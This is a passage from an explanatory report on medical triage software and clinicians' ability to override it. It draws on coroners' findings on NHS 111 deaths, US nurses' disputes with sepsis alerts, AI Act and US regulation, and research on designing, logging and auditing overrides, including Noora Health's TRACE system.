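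When the out-of-hours doctor phoned at 6.52pm, William was asleep, so the doctor couldn't hear him cry. The doctor also couldn't see the records of William's earlier appointments. He asked William's mother whether she would like to bring him to a clinic, but when she asked for his professional opinion, he said it was best to let William sleep.

There was also a problem before the 111 call. A GP examined William the previous afternoon and recalled a temperature of 40°C, but did not measure his heart rate. The investigators concluded that the GP should have sent William to hospital. The case is good evidence that a script can discard a sign that a listener could hear, but weaker evidence that a doctor would have acted on it.

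In its 2016 response, NHS England accepted the need to review how well the script detected sepsis. It delayed a new release of NHS Pathways to add changes for babies and toddlers, including a question about whether the child was "severely ill". Parents can answer that only if they know what severe illness looks like.

### Another baby, ten years later

Coroners in England and Wales must report to an organisation when an inquest leads them to believe that the organisation could prevent future deaths. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* found 11 such reports between 2015 and 2019 that raised safety concerns about the NHS Pathways software. Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* reports that Ian Arrow, a senior coroner, warned that call handlers would lack adequate help in recognising acutely unwell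 children unless the software was changed.

In June 2024, Oscar Keenan's father phoned NHS 111 because his 30-day-old son was having trouble breathing. The script led to a call within the hour from a GP, who told the parents to take him to hospital immediately. Oscar died there of sepsis the same day. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Oscar Keenan*, the coroner wrote that the algorithm was not effective in assessing a deteriorating newborn and criticised "total reliance" on it.

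NHS England replied that the algorithm had functioned as intended and needed no changes. It also agreed with the ambulance service's audit, which found that the Health Advisor should have started the complex call process, because Oscar's breathing was audible on the line and his father's description was worrying. The ambulance service's chief executive said an ambulance should have gone to the family after the call, according to BBC News' *Coroner raises concerns over 111 after baby death*.

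If the algorithm worked as intended and the outcome was still wrong, its safety must depend on how well the Health Advisor listens. That is a heavy responsibility for someone without clinical training who has learned to work through a script. The ambulance service has since developed a training package on breathing, which is sensible but arguably late, because investigators had described much the same gap after William Mead's death.

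### When escalation reaches a clinician

Sometimes the Health Advisor does pass on the doubt and the clinician gets it wrong. In June 2020 the mother of Hannah Royle, an autistic, non-verbal 16-year-old, told NHS 111 that Hannah kept retching and that her abdomen was "tight as a drum". After three "not sure" answers the Health Advisor consulted a clinician, as the rules required. The clinician told him to ask more questions, and he then asked Hannah's mother to drive her to hospital. Hannah's heart stopped on the way. She had a twisted stomach, and she died eleven days after the call.

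Henderson (2021), in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*, found that both of the family's calls had given staff enough information to recognise a complex case. She also found that the clinical adviser had no relevant experience of emergency nursing and had not assessed Hannah's condition robustly enough. The algorithm did not allow for a patient who could not describe her pain.

Muluembet Yohanes died in similar circumstances in February 2025. Four days after she came home from an operation on a large tumour of the pituitary, a gland beneath the brain, her son told NHS 111 about the surgery and her vomiting. The handler recorded the operation as a head injury. This mistake gave her a higher priority than a correct entry would have, and a clinician phoned within the hour.

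The clinician knew about the operation but still advised managing the vomiting at home. The hospital had told Yohanes to seek help immediately if she vomited more than once, because vomiting after this surgery can be a sign of dangerously low sodium. Melanie Sarah Lee (2026), in *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, notes that neither service asked whether the hospital had given her this kind of advice. Lee could not say whether earlier recognition would have saved Yohanes.

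The ambulance service wanted the guidance on head injury and vomiting to mention neurosurgery. NHS England (2026) declined, saying that the system works from symptoms and cannot include a question for every procedure. That is a reasonable objection to adding a question, but it makes the alternatives more important. NHS England points to a question about operations in the past seven days, but concedes that a call may end before the Health Advisor reaches it. Yohanes's operation was exactly seven days before her son's call. Patients with a management plan from a hospital have a separate route, and NHS England is reviewing the training for it so that staff consider it even when a caller doesn't mention surgery.

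These two cases weaken the assumption that involving a clinician is a safeguard in itself. A clinician who phones back has the right to disagree with the software, but knows only what the caller says and might not ask about the fact that matters.

### Questions that callers misunderstand

In other deaths, decisive information never reached anyone who could have acted on it because of the script's wording or the choice of script. Roman Barr, 22, had an asthma attack in December 2023. The call handler asked whether he was "a deathly colour", a phrase his father did not understand. His father explained that Roman had a darker skin tone. Roman's lips were bluish, but nobody asked about them.

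Linda Lee (2026), in *Roman Barr*, concluded that clearer wording would probably have put Barr in the most urgent ambulance category, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him. A review had already recommended new wording, but those responsible for the content of NHS Pathways had not accepted the recommendation. The father had the evidence, and the Health Advisor could not override the tool because of a sign she never heard about.

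Christine Clegg, who was 79 and had dementia, fell at her care home in 2025. A staff member told NHS 111 that she had "put herself on the floor" and had a bump on her head. The operator followed the script for scratches, grazes and minor wounds, which ended in first-aid advice. She had a bleed around the brain and died days later. Robinson (2026), in *Christine Clegg*, points out that the head-injury script would have brought in a clinician even if every answer had been negative. She suggests removing injuries above the neck from the minor-wounds script, which would protect patients without relying on a Health Advisor to sense that something was wrong.

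Harris (2026), in *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, identified a question missing from NHS Pathways before the gap had contributed to a death. Kenneth Cully bled to death from his foot in September 2025, after an ambulance service using a different triage system put him in the second-most-urgent category. When the local service moved to NHS Pathways, it checked whether the new system would have identified the danger, and found no question about whether the bleeding was under control. An inquest heard that the same breathing complaint was likely to get a different ambulance response under the two systems, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau*.

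An override would not have saved every patient. Harris found that upgrading Cully's call would not have prevented his death, because no ambulance was near enough. Coroners' reports show how escalation fails, but we can't tell from them how often it fails, because they describe only patients who died, while staff and patients use NHS Pathways for more than 2.5 million assessments a month.

### Online forms that no clinician reads in time

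When patients contact a general practice through an online form, a clinician may have no chance to override a triage decision because she never sees the request. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who submitted a second request because a skin problem was getting worse. The second form didn't mention the history. Administrative staff assumed that the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery.

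Some GPs told HSSIB they worried about making decisions from the limited information on a form, and not all had been trained to do so. HSSIB found few reports of serious harm, but staff admitted they didn't always report it.

Reception staff may also lack a clear way to escalate a case. Pulse Today's *Coroner concerns over large GP provider's use of 'call centres'* reports that, after a 22-month-old girl died of sepsis in 2022, a coroner was concerned that a care navigator, who directs patients' requests at a general practice, might not know whom to pass a case to.

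Two inquests found that information entered into NHS 111 online may not reach other services. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chloe Ellis*, emergency-department clinicians can see the results of an online assessment only if the connection has been commissioned. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lee Armstrong* describes an ambulance service that did not receive patients' online answers. The coroner feared that callers would assume the call handler already knew their history and so would not repeat it.

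### Nurses who disagreed with an alert

American nurses' complaints are different because in these cases the nurse had examined the patient and formed a view. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert warned that one of her patients might have sepsis. Beebe believed the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can produce the same abnormal white-cell count as an infection. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood that the protocol required.

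In *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Associated Press, 2025), Matthew Perrone reports that a sepsis alert called for Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, to give a patient a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis, and failing kidneys can't clear that much fluid. A supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. A nearby doctor stepped in and ordered a slow infusion instead.

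Hospitals answer complaints like these by saying that the tools support clinicians, save time and do not replace anyone's judgement. That may well be the policy, but it is little help to a nurse whose supervisor has just told her to follow the alert.

The two cases also differ in what the nurse wanted to change. Beebe wanted to dismiss a warning. Requiring a nurse to ask a doctor first is defensible in that case, because a downgrade needs strong evidence. Hart's patient might have had sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment that followed automatically from the alert, and he had good reason to because the patient was on dialysis. A hospital that requires permission to dismiss an alert should not need the same rule for a nurse who wants to raise the urgency or pause a dangerous treatment.

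The best-known figures on how often this happens come from a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, which campaigns against some uses of AI. Bannon reports that 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make a choice they believed was not in the patient's interest. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

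In a later survey, in 2024, the union asked about acuity scores that software calculates from a patient's record. Hospitals can use these scores to decide how many nurses a ward needs. More than two-thirds of the nurses whose employers used them said the scores did not match their own assessments. Neither survey establishes whether the nurses were right, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the surveys are better evidence that restrictions exist than of how common they are.

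Restrictions are not universal. Nurses in the American study by Taylor and colleagues and in the Canadian study were free to assign their own triage levels.

### Pressures in both directions

A rule that allows overrides may have little effect if using it is slow or risky. If a nurse needs a doctor's sign-off, she must find one, explain the problem and wait, while accepting the recommendation may take one click. Alerts also arrive during other work. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise argues that hospitals redesigning emergency triage need to involve a working triage nurse. The nurse knows what it is like to receive an alert halfway through an assessment, which adds to a health records expert's knowledge of how alerts travel through the system.

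Goettl praises sepsis models that can connect a slowly rising heart rate with an old infection that the patient forgot to mention. But he complains that developers often build clinical tools without involving nurses and then give them to nurses, sometimes to solve a problem they didn't have.

Liability can push a clinician towards either overriding a triage tool or following it. If she overrides the tool and the patient dies, the record shows that she rejected a warning or a recommendation. But following the tool isn't a complete defence. Bannon describes a nurse on a Kaiser Permanente advice line who followed the software's options for a man with a bad cough, chest pain and fever, and booked a telephone appointment. He died days later. An arbitrator found the nurse negligent and held Kaiser responsible as her employer.

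*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors as a jury might. When an AI system recommended standard care, participants viewed doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the system recommended something unusual, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it. A doctor worried about being sued therefore has some reason to agree with the software when its advice is conventional, regardless of how the patient looks. However, the participants read only short descriptions, while real juries hear experts from both sides.

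### What the law requires

Laws on triage software could protect clinicians' judgement by requiring developers to make an override possible, giving clinicians a right to use it, or forbidding employers to punish them for using it. Existing rules mostly do the first.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it gives clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer | A design that lets a human overseer disregard or reverse an output |
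| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital or other user of the system | An overseer with the training and authority to do the job |
| US medical-device law | The developer | An incentive for software to show the basis of its advice |
| US rule on patient care decision support tools | Healthcare providers that receive federal money | Efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use |
| NHS Pathways licence | NHS 111 and 999 providers | Immediate access to a clinician for Health Advisors |

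The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, along with software that classifies emergency calls. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its recommendations.

Article 14 places a duty on whoever designs the system, and an override button would partly meet it. Article 26 addresses working conditions more directly, because it requires the hospital to give the overseer authority and support as well as training. But the hospital chooses the overseer and could pick a senior doctor, in which case the triage nurse who sees that a patient looks grey would need permission to override the tool, much as Beebe did.

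None of this was binding in December 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start that August, but the EU postponed them in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, including triage, and the later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices.

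The Act may also fail to cover some of the tools that cause concern. It does not count software as AI if the software only follows rules written by people. A European telephone service with a script like NHS Pathways could therefore fall outside Article 14, even though its staff have less freedom than a nurse using a statistical model. The word "emergency" plainly covers a hospital's triage desk, but it is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about chest pain.

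US federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so symptom checkers for the public don't qualify for it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the exemption in guidance called *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version took a strict view of software for time-critical decisions, because clinicians may not have time to check its reasoning. This concern applies to busy triage desks. A January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the review condition is part of the statute, which guidance can't change.

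The exemption helps clinicians indirectly. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation has a reason to show why the software gave its answer, and a nurse who can see the reason can spot a mistake. But the law governs the product, so a hospital can still require two signatures to override the software, even if it shows the reasons for its answers perfectly.

The anti-discrimination rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act does apply to the hospital. Providers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The deadline for compliance was May 2025. The rule defines these tools more broadly than the European one does, including flowcharts and paper checklists as well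 as AI. An override may be one way to correct a biased recommendation, but the rule doesn't give an individual nurse the right to make one. The Kaiser audit by Sax and colleagues also shows that nurses' own ratings can be unequal.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. The main protection for a Health Advisor who doubts a result is the NHS Pathways licence, a contract that requires providers to keep clinicians available. Two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their software, require a formal assessment of clinical hazards. An assessor could list "staff cannot override a wrong result" as a hazard, but neither standard requires that staff make the final decision.

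Registered nurses also have a professional duty under the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code to act without delay if they believe a patient's safety is at risk. This duty supports a nurse who upgrades the tired man's case and makes it harder for a nurse who ignored his colour to blame the software. The code doesn't apply to Health Advisors, who are not registered nurses.

### Protection from reprisal

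Most laws that protect staff from punishment were written for people who report a problem, which is different from overriding a tool. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. British employment law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety, and California protects health workers who complain about the quality of care. A nurse who tells a regulator that a sepsis alert is dangerous could have a claim under such laws if her employer dismisses her for it. Her position is much less certain if she is dismissed for ignoring the alert.

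Texas comes closer to protecting the override itself. Its "safe harbor" law allows a nurse to request a review by other nurses when an employer tells her to do something she believes would violate her duty to a patient, and it forbids retaliation for a request made in good faith. The law predates current AI tools and doesn't mention them, but it describes the kind of conflict Hart faced when a supervisor insisted on fluids for a dialysis patient. A nurse must normally make the request at the time, which is hard to do in an emergency.

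National Nurses United's list of demands, the *Nurses' and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024), is more direct. It includes a right for nurses to exercise their professional judgement when an employer introduces AI, but it has no legal force. A law granting this right would help triage nurses only if it protected those who overrode the tool in good faith and turned out to be wrong, because even justified decisions to rate a patient as more urgent often prove unnecessary.

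## How should an override be built, recorded and learned from?

A nurse who is allowed to override a triage tool needs a quick way to do it on a busy shift, and the hospital needs a record it can learn from. The evidence on override design covers separate steps rather than the whole process, and much of it comes from prescribing software, where doctors have overridden alerts for years.

### From first impression to escalation

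The nurse should record her own rating before the tool's recommendation appears, which takes one tap. In the experiments on automation bias, clinicians became less accurate after seeing wrong advice, and wrong advice can't influence a rating she has already entered. She may still change her mind afterwards, and often she should. If the hospital stores both ratings, it can count how often nurses abandon a correct first impression and distinguish nurses who agreed with the tool from those who gave in to it.

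The screen should then show the recommendation with the inputs behind it. The American model in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* does part of this by calculating how much each input contributed to the prediction (its Shapley value) and turning the result into a short explanation in plain language. The explanation can show a nurse that the tired man's age raised his estimated risk. It can't include his colour, which was never an input, so the screen should also list the empty fields and show whether anybody asked about them.

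Staff need to see the explanation for a suggestion while they are still deciding whether to follow it. In *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024) evaluated software that suggests a team, a type of appointment and an urgency for requests to UK general practices. Its developer could explain any suggestion by re-entering the patient's answers and checking how each rule responded. Staff didn't see this explanation while they were deciding, so it could help an inquiry after an incident but couldn't help staff prevent one.

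Overriding should take one step. In the software that Wilson and colleagues studied, staff could approve all three suggestions with a single click or change any of them separately. This layout is reasonable, but it makes agreeing the quickest choice. A "more urgent" button beside the "approve" button would make raising the urgency just as quick.

The wording of the buttons matters too. The practices replaced eight urgency labels, including time-based ones such as "24-hour" and "3-day", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". The developer had matched each old label to a new one, so the proportion in each category should have stayed roughly the same. The proportions shifted significantly before the algorithm had influenced any decisions.

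An upgrade also has to reach somebody who can act on it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined drug interaction warnings at ten American healthcare organisations. Some prescribers dismissed a warning with the reason "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", but the software did not necessarily send anything to that person, so the record may show a handover that never happened.

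A triage override should page a named person, who has to accept the case within a fixed time, perhaps five minutes for a suspected emergency. If nobody accepts, the software pages the next person on the list and alerts the nurse. The time limit is especially useful with the Emergency Severity Index, which sets no deadline for a level 2 patient. The names must come from an up-to-date rota, since paging a doctor who has gone home wastes the five minutes.

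### Different rules for upgrades and downgrades

Since a downgrade needs stronger evidence than an upgrade, the software can apply different rules to each.

| Change | When it takes effect | What the clinician supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | At once | The sign or reason, which she can add later in the shift |
| Downgrade after a new measurement | When the measurement is on the record | The measurement and a reason |
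| Downgrade on judgement alone | When a second clinician agrees | A reason |
| Pause in a treatment that an alert has triggered | At once | A reason, and a call to a doctor |

The last row would have covered Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who objected to giving a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid. When a clinician lowers a patient's urgency on judgement alone, the second clinician should rate the patient before seeing the first clinician's opinion, and the patient should keep the higher urgency until that second rating is made. A small unit with no second clinician on site at night can consult one by video, or leave the patient at the higher level and accept a longer queue.

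Developers can build the same asymmetry into the tool. In the general-practice software, one program applies a set of rules to the patient's answers to fixed questions. A second program compares anything the patient has typed with an index of worrying phrases, allowing for inexact matches. It can raise the urgency but never lower it. If the tired man ticks the mildest option and then types "have to stop for breath when I talk", the second program might catch what the first one missed.

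The phrase check can't catch a sign that isn't on the form. It also acted on forms that the main rules were supposed to ignore, such as some routine reviews, so staff received suggestions when they expected none.

Checks that can only raise the urgency also add up. Suppose that each one wrongly escalates 2% of the patients who don't need urgent care, and that their errors are independent. With ten checks, the share of these patients escalated is:

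1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Each new check seems harmless on its own, and after a missed emergency it is hard to argue against adding another. Someone therefore needs the authority to narrow or remove a check when evidence shows that it mostly raises false alarms.

### A sample record

Suppose the tired man fills in a form on a tablet at an urgent-care clinic, the tool recommends a routine appointment, and the nurse overrides it. The record of the override might contain the following. All the details are invented.

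| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Nurse's first rating | Emergency (10:02) |
| Inputs | Age 74; male; main symptom "tired"; breathlessness "mild" |
| Missing fields | Breathless lying flat: asked, patient unsure. Oxygen saturation: not measured. Medical history: records not connected |
| Tool version | Rules 4.2, questionnaire 7 |
| Recommendation | Routine appointment (10:03) |
| Override | Upgrade to emergency (10:03) |
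| Sign observed | Grey face; stops for breath between phrases |
| Reason | The tool had no input for the sign |
| Escalation | Dr Shah paged 10:03, accepted 10:05; limit five minutes |
| Later measurements | Oxygen saturation 91%, heart rate 108, breathing rate 24 (10:06) |
| Outcome | Admitted with heart failure (added the next day) |

The nurse taps a level twice, types a few words about the sign and picks a reason. The software can fill in almost everything else, but someone at the clinic must get the outcome from the hospital.

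The sign and the reason have separate fields because different people need them. Dr Shah needs to know that the man is grey, while the developer needs to know that the tool had no way to record it. A few hundred similar records might justify adding a question to the tool. The records would also preserve the kind of observation that GPs tend to leave out of referral letters.

The times show that the nurse acted before anyone had measured the man's oxygen saturation. Without them, a reviewer might think that the tool had ignored a reading of 91%, or that the nurse had simply read a monitor.

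The version field covers the questionnaire as well as the rules, because one can be updated without the other. Wilson and colleagues found that the developer had updated some questionnaires before full deployment without adapting the algorithm to the new designs.

### Why menus of reasons fill with empty entries

Prescribing software warns doctors when a medicine may interact with or duplicate another, or exceed a dose limit. Doctors override most of these warnings, and many systems ask them why. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.23 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where physicians had to choose their answer from a menu.

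Physicians chose "no reason selected" in 37.7% of cases and "physician approved override" in another 43.4%. The second entry only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, so about four in five records contain no reason. Physicians also typed 13,461 comments, 68% of which were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

The physicians weren't necessarily careless. On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered. A single prescription for 9 mg of warfarin, made up from tablets of different strengths, could set off several duplicate-drug alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. Their sample had similar numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate-drug alerts are far more common than the rest. Weighting each type by its frequency raises the appropriate share to roughly 87%.

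However, only 43% of the overrides for new drug allergies were appropriate. Overall, most of the decisions were sound, but no one could have identified the dangerous ones from the stated reasons alone.

At the ten American organisations, prescribers overrode 91% of the interaction alerts. The menus for recording why offered between 3 and 100 reasons. Where reasons were optional, prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides, depending on the site. In 84,911 cases the reason had nothing to do with drug interactions, for example "Patient is NOT pregnant". Many sites used one menu for every kind of alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people choose the top entry, or any entry, to get on with their work.

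An "other" option doesn't solve this. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary-care prescribers chose it for 98 of 496 overrides and gave an explanation in only 18 of those. Even genuine explanations may not help the next person who reads them. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note that pharmacists often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous.

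Many of the meaningful entries are promises. The most common category at the American sites was "will monitor or take precautions", but ordering the monitoring was usually a separate task that a busy prescriber could forget. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood pressure alerts for people with kidney disease, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 283 cases they promised to measure the pressure again. The triage equivalent is "will keep an eye on him". If a nurse selects "recheck in 15 minutes", the software should create the task, assign it to somebody and sound a reminder.

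Triage software has one advantage over prescribing software, because overrides of triage tools can be much rarer. The nurses in the Canadian emergency department changed 8.5% of the program's ratings, and people who are asked for a reason less often may give better ones. A menu for triage could have four entries:

- I saw, heard or smelt a sign that the tool did not receive
- One of the tool's inputs is wrong
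- The patient's history changes the picture
- I weigh the same facts differently

A hospital needs to know how often the last entry applies, even though it may look like an admission of weakness, because Meehl's research casts the most doubt on these overrides.

### Complaints as fault reports

Typed reasons for an override are messier than menu choices, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to list. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) examined what clinicians at Partners HealthCare in Boston had typed when they overrode alerts. Of the 282 alert rules in use, 120 had drawn at least ten comments. The researchers compared a sample of the comments with patients' charts and the logic of each rule. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that needed improvement, together 27% of the rules in use.

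One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The alert was supposed to appear if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it for 90 days. It also appeared when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means blood cells in the sample had burst. One clinician commented that the patient's potassium was 4.3. After the hospital group corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

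Ranking the rules by how often they drew a comment identified the faulty ones slightly less well than chance, with an AUROC of 0.487. Ranking them by the share of comments containing words and punctuation that showed irritation raised this to 0.723. Of the top 20 rules in this second ranking, 16 had a fault, compared with about 12 in a random selection of 20. When an alert failed to recognise carvedilol as a beta blocker, one clinician wrote "you are stupid", which was more useful to the hospital than "physician approved override" would have been.

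Partners HealthCare now emails every comment within a day to the team that maintains the rules. A larger collection may need sorting first. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center typed 85,886 comments in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries more complete than two physicians' summaries and about as accurate. A summary of common themes could still leave out a lone comment describing a rare danger, so somebody should keep searching the original comments for words such as "died" or "missed".

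### Noora Health's maternity service in India

Noora Health, a non-profit, has built a triage system around corrections from its own staff. Families who have left hospital send it more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Nurses answer them and decide which patients need immediate care in person. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) describes how the organisation replaced its first triage tool.

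The first tool gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message described an emergency. Nurses could mark its mistakes, but finding the cause meant reading the model's reasoning one message at a time. The new system, TRACE, splits the task:

1. A language model translates the message into English.
2. A language model picks out symptoms from a vocabulary that clinicians wrote, which links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. It also notes details such as the stage of pregnancy.
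3. Ordinary code applies the clinicians' rules to the symptoms, those details and the patient's stored profile, and decides whether to flag an emergency.

Clinicians wrote 231 rules at the start. Under these rules, a seizure always counts as an emergency, reduced movement of the baby counts only in the second and third trimesters, and burning urination during pregnancy counts only if the woman also has a fever.

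Jagga and colleagues tested several versions on 427 real messages. Two clinicians had classed 147 of these as emergencies. Recall, the share of emergencies that a system catches, rose from 0.565 with the first tool to 0.810 with TRACE. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | Under-triage rate | False alarms (of 280 other messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
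| Language model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 43.5% | 44 |
| Language model with the written rules | 123 | 16.3% | 87 |
| TRACE | 119 | 19.0% | 73 |

The written rules account for most of the improvement. A language model given the rules in its instructions caught about as many emergencies as TRACE did, and the difference could be due to chance. But TRACE also raised 29 more false alarms than the first tool.

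TRACE's main advantage is that staff can trace a mistake to its cause and send it to someone who can correct it. In one validation case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The language model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule applied only to women enrolled in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and she was enrolled in general health. Clinicians could fix that by widening the rule. In another case, someone asked what to do if an unborn baby had swelling on its lungs, and the model wrongly recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing. The rule was sound, so that error went to the engineers.

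Noora Health introduced TRACE in June 2026. By the time of the preprint, it had handled 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them as emergencies. Nurses had marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as over-escalated, and clinicians had added 48 rules.

The 17.8% is probably too low. In the test, clinicians judged 73 of TRACE's 192 flags (38%) to be false alarms. The test messages may have been harder than everyday ones, as TRACE flagged 45% of them compared with 18.7% in live use. But a nurse in a hurry may also leave a false alarm unmarked. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure can make mistakes or depart from the protocol when they correct the system, so they used clinicians' labels in the test. Those labels aren't perfect either, since the two clinicians initially agreed on only 83% of the messages.

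The evidence on missed emergencies is weaker still. According to the preprint, they did not increase, but its evidence is that nurses did not report more of them. A nurse can report a miss only if she notices it, and she may read a message less carefully when the software hasn't flagged it. Noora Health plans to check the accuracy of the nurses' corrections. It also plans a randomised trial of the wider WhatsApp service, which should show whether patients benefit.

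Clinicians can add a rule without running another full test of the language model, which saves time and money. They should still check how each change affects past messages, because a new emergency rule can add false alarms and narrowing a rule can cause missed emergencies. This check would cost very little, because the organisation could apply the changed rules to symptoms the model has already extracted.

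### Reading the override log

A hospital that keeps such records can calculate several rates from them.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade rate | Upgrades ÷ all recommendations | Groups of patients whom the tool may underrate |
| Downgrade rate | Downgrades ÷ all recommendations | False alarms, or staff taking risks |
| Switch rate | First ratings changed to match the tool ÷ first ratings that differed from it | How strongly the tool influences staff |
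| Late escalations | Escalations accepted after the limit ÷ all escalations | Gaps in the rota |
| Empty reasons | Overrides without a usable reason ÷ all overrides | A bad menu, or too many prompts |

Each rate should be broken down by tool version, department and patient group, partly to show whether overrides reduce or increase racial differences like those in the Kaiser audit.

A low override rate doesn't by itself show that the tool is accurate, because nurses who have stopped checking the tool, or who need permission to disagree with it, also rarely override it. The switch rate, which is how often nurses who first disagree with the tool change their rating to match it, helps explain a low override rate. If nurses often disagree at first but nearly always switch, the low override rate reflects the tool's influence as much as its accuracy.

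A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Physicians in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* could override an alert and then act on it later by stopping a drug or ordering an ECG, so an alert counted as overridden may still have helped the patient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency-department alert whose override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were, so the rate could change from one night to the next even if the software and staff stayed the same.

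Outcomes seem to offer a firmer test, but they are biased evidence because the override changes the patient's treatment. Suppose that nurses upgrade 100 patients, 20 of whom would have deteriorated if they had waited. Prompt care prevents this in 15 of them. The log then shows that five of the 100 deteriorated, and a manager might conclude that 95 of the upgrades were unnecessary. The benefit of the upgrades is the difference between two rates:

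benefit = P(deteriorates if the tool's advice stands) − P(deteriorates after the upgrade) = 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points

The log contains only the second rate. Comparing the upgraded patients with the rest doesn't reveal the first, because the nurses upgraded patients who looked ill. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if a high rating itself makes doctors more willing to admit a patient, as may have happened in the Canadian study.

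Findings from the first few minutes are less affected by this problem. The tired man's oxygen saturation was 91% before anyone treated him, so it supports the nurse's decision whatever happened to him later. For less obvious cases, a reviewer can read the information available at the time, without seeing the outcome or which rating came from the tool. To measure the benefit, a hospital could introduce the override system in randomly chosen departments first, much as the CONCERN trial did with its early-warning score, and compare all their patients with all those in the other departments.

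### Finding the misses that nobody reported

An override log contains only the cases in which somebody disagreed with the tool, so it misses patients whom the nurse and the tool both underrate. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a Saudi study, has the same limitation. An emergency physician and GPT-4 each triaged the patients, and a consultant who didn't know either rating reviewed a case only if the two differed. Mistakes that the physician and GPT-4 both made therefore went undetected.

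Alerts that should have appeared but didn't are a similar problem, since clinicians can't complain about a warning they never saw. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found these failures particularly difficult to detect. Common causes of malfunctions included software upgrades, changes to codes and fields, and rules switched off by accident. A hospital can catch some of them by running a fixed set of test patients through the tool every night and checking for changes, such as an emergency patient now rated as routine.

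Test patients can't reveal errors that nobody has anticipated. The hospital has to look for those by following up a fairly large random sample of the patients whose low rating everyone accepted. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 patients has a 22% chance of containing no misses (0.995³⁰⁰). When a sample of n patients contains no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 300 patients that limit is 1%, equivalent to 100 missed emergencies among 10,000 accepted low ratings.

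Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they sample more heavily from high-risk groups, such as patients with empty fields. They must then weight the results by the size of each group. In this invented example, they follow up 200 patients from each of two groups.
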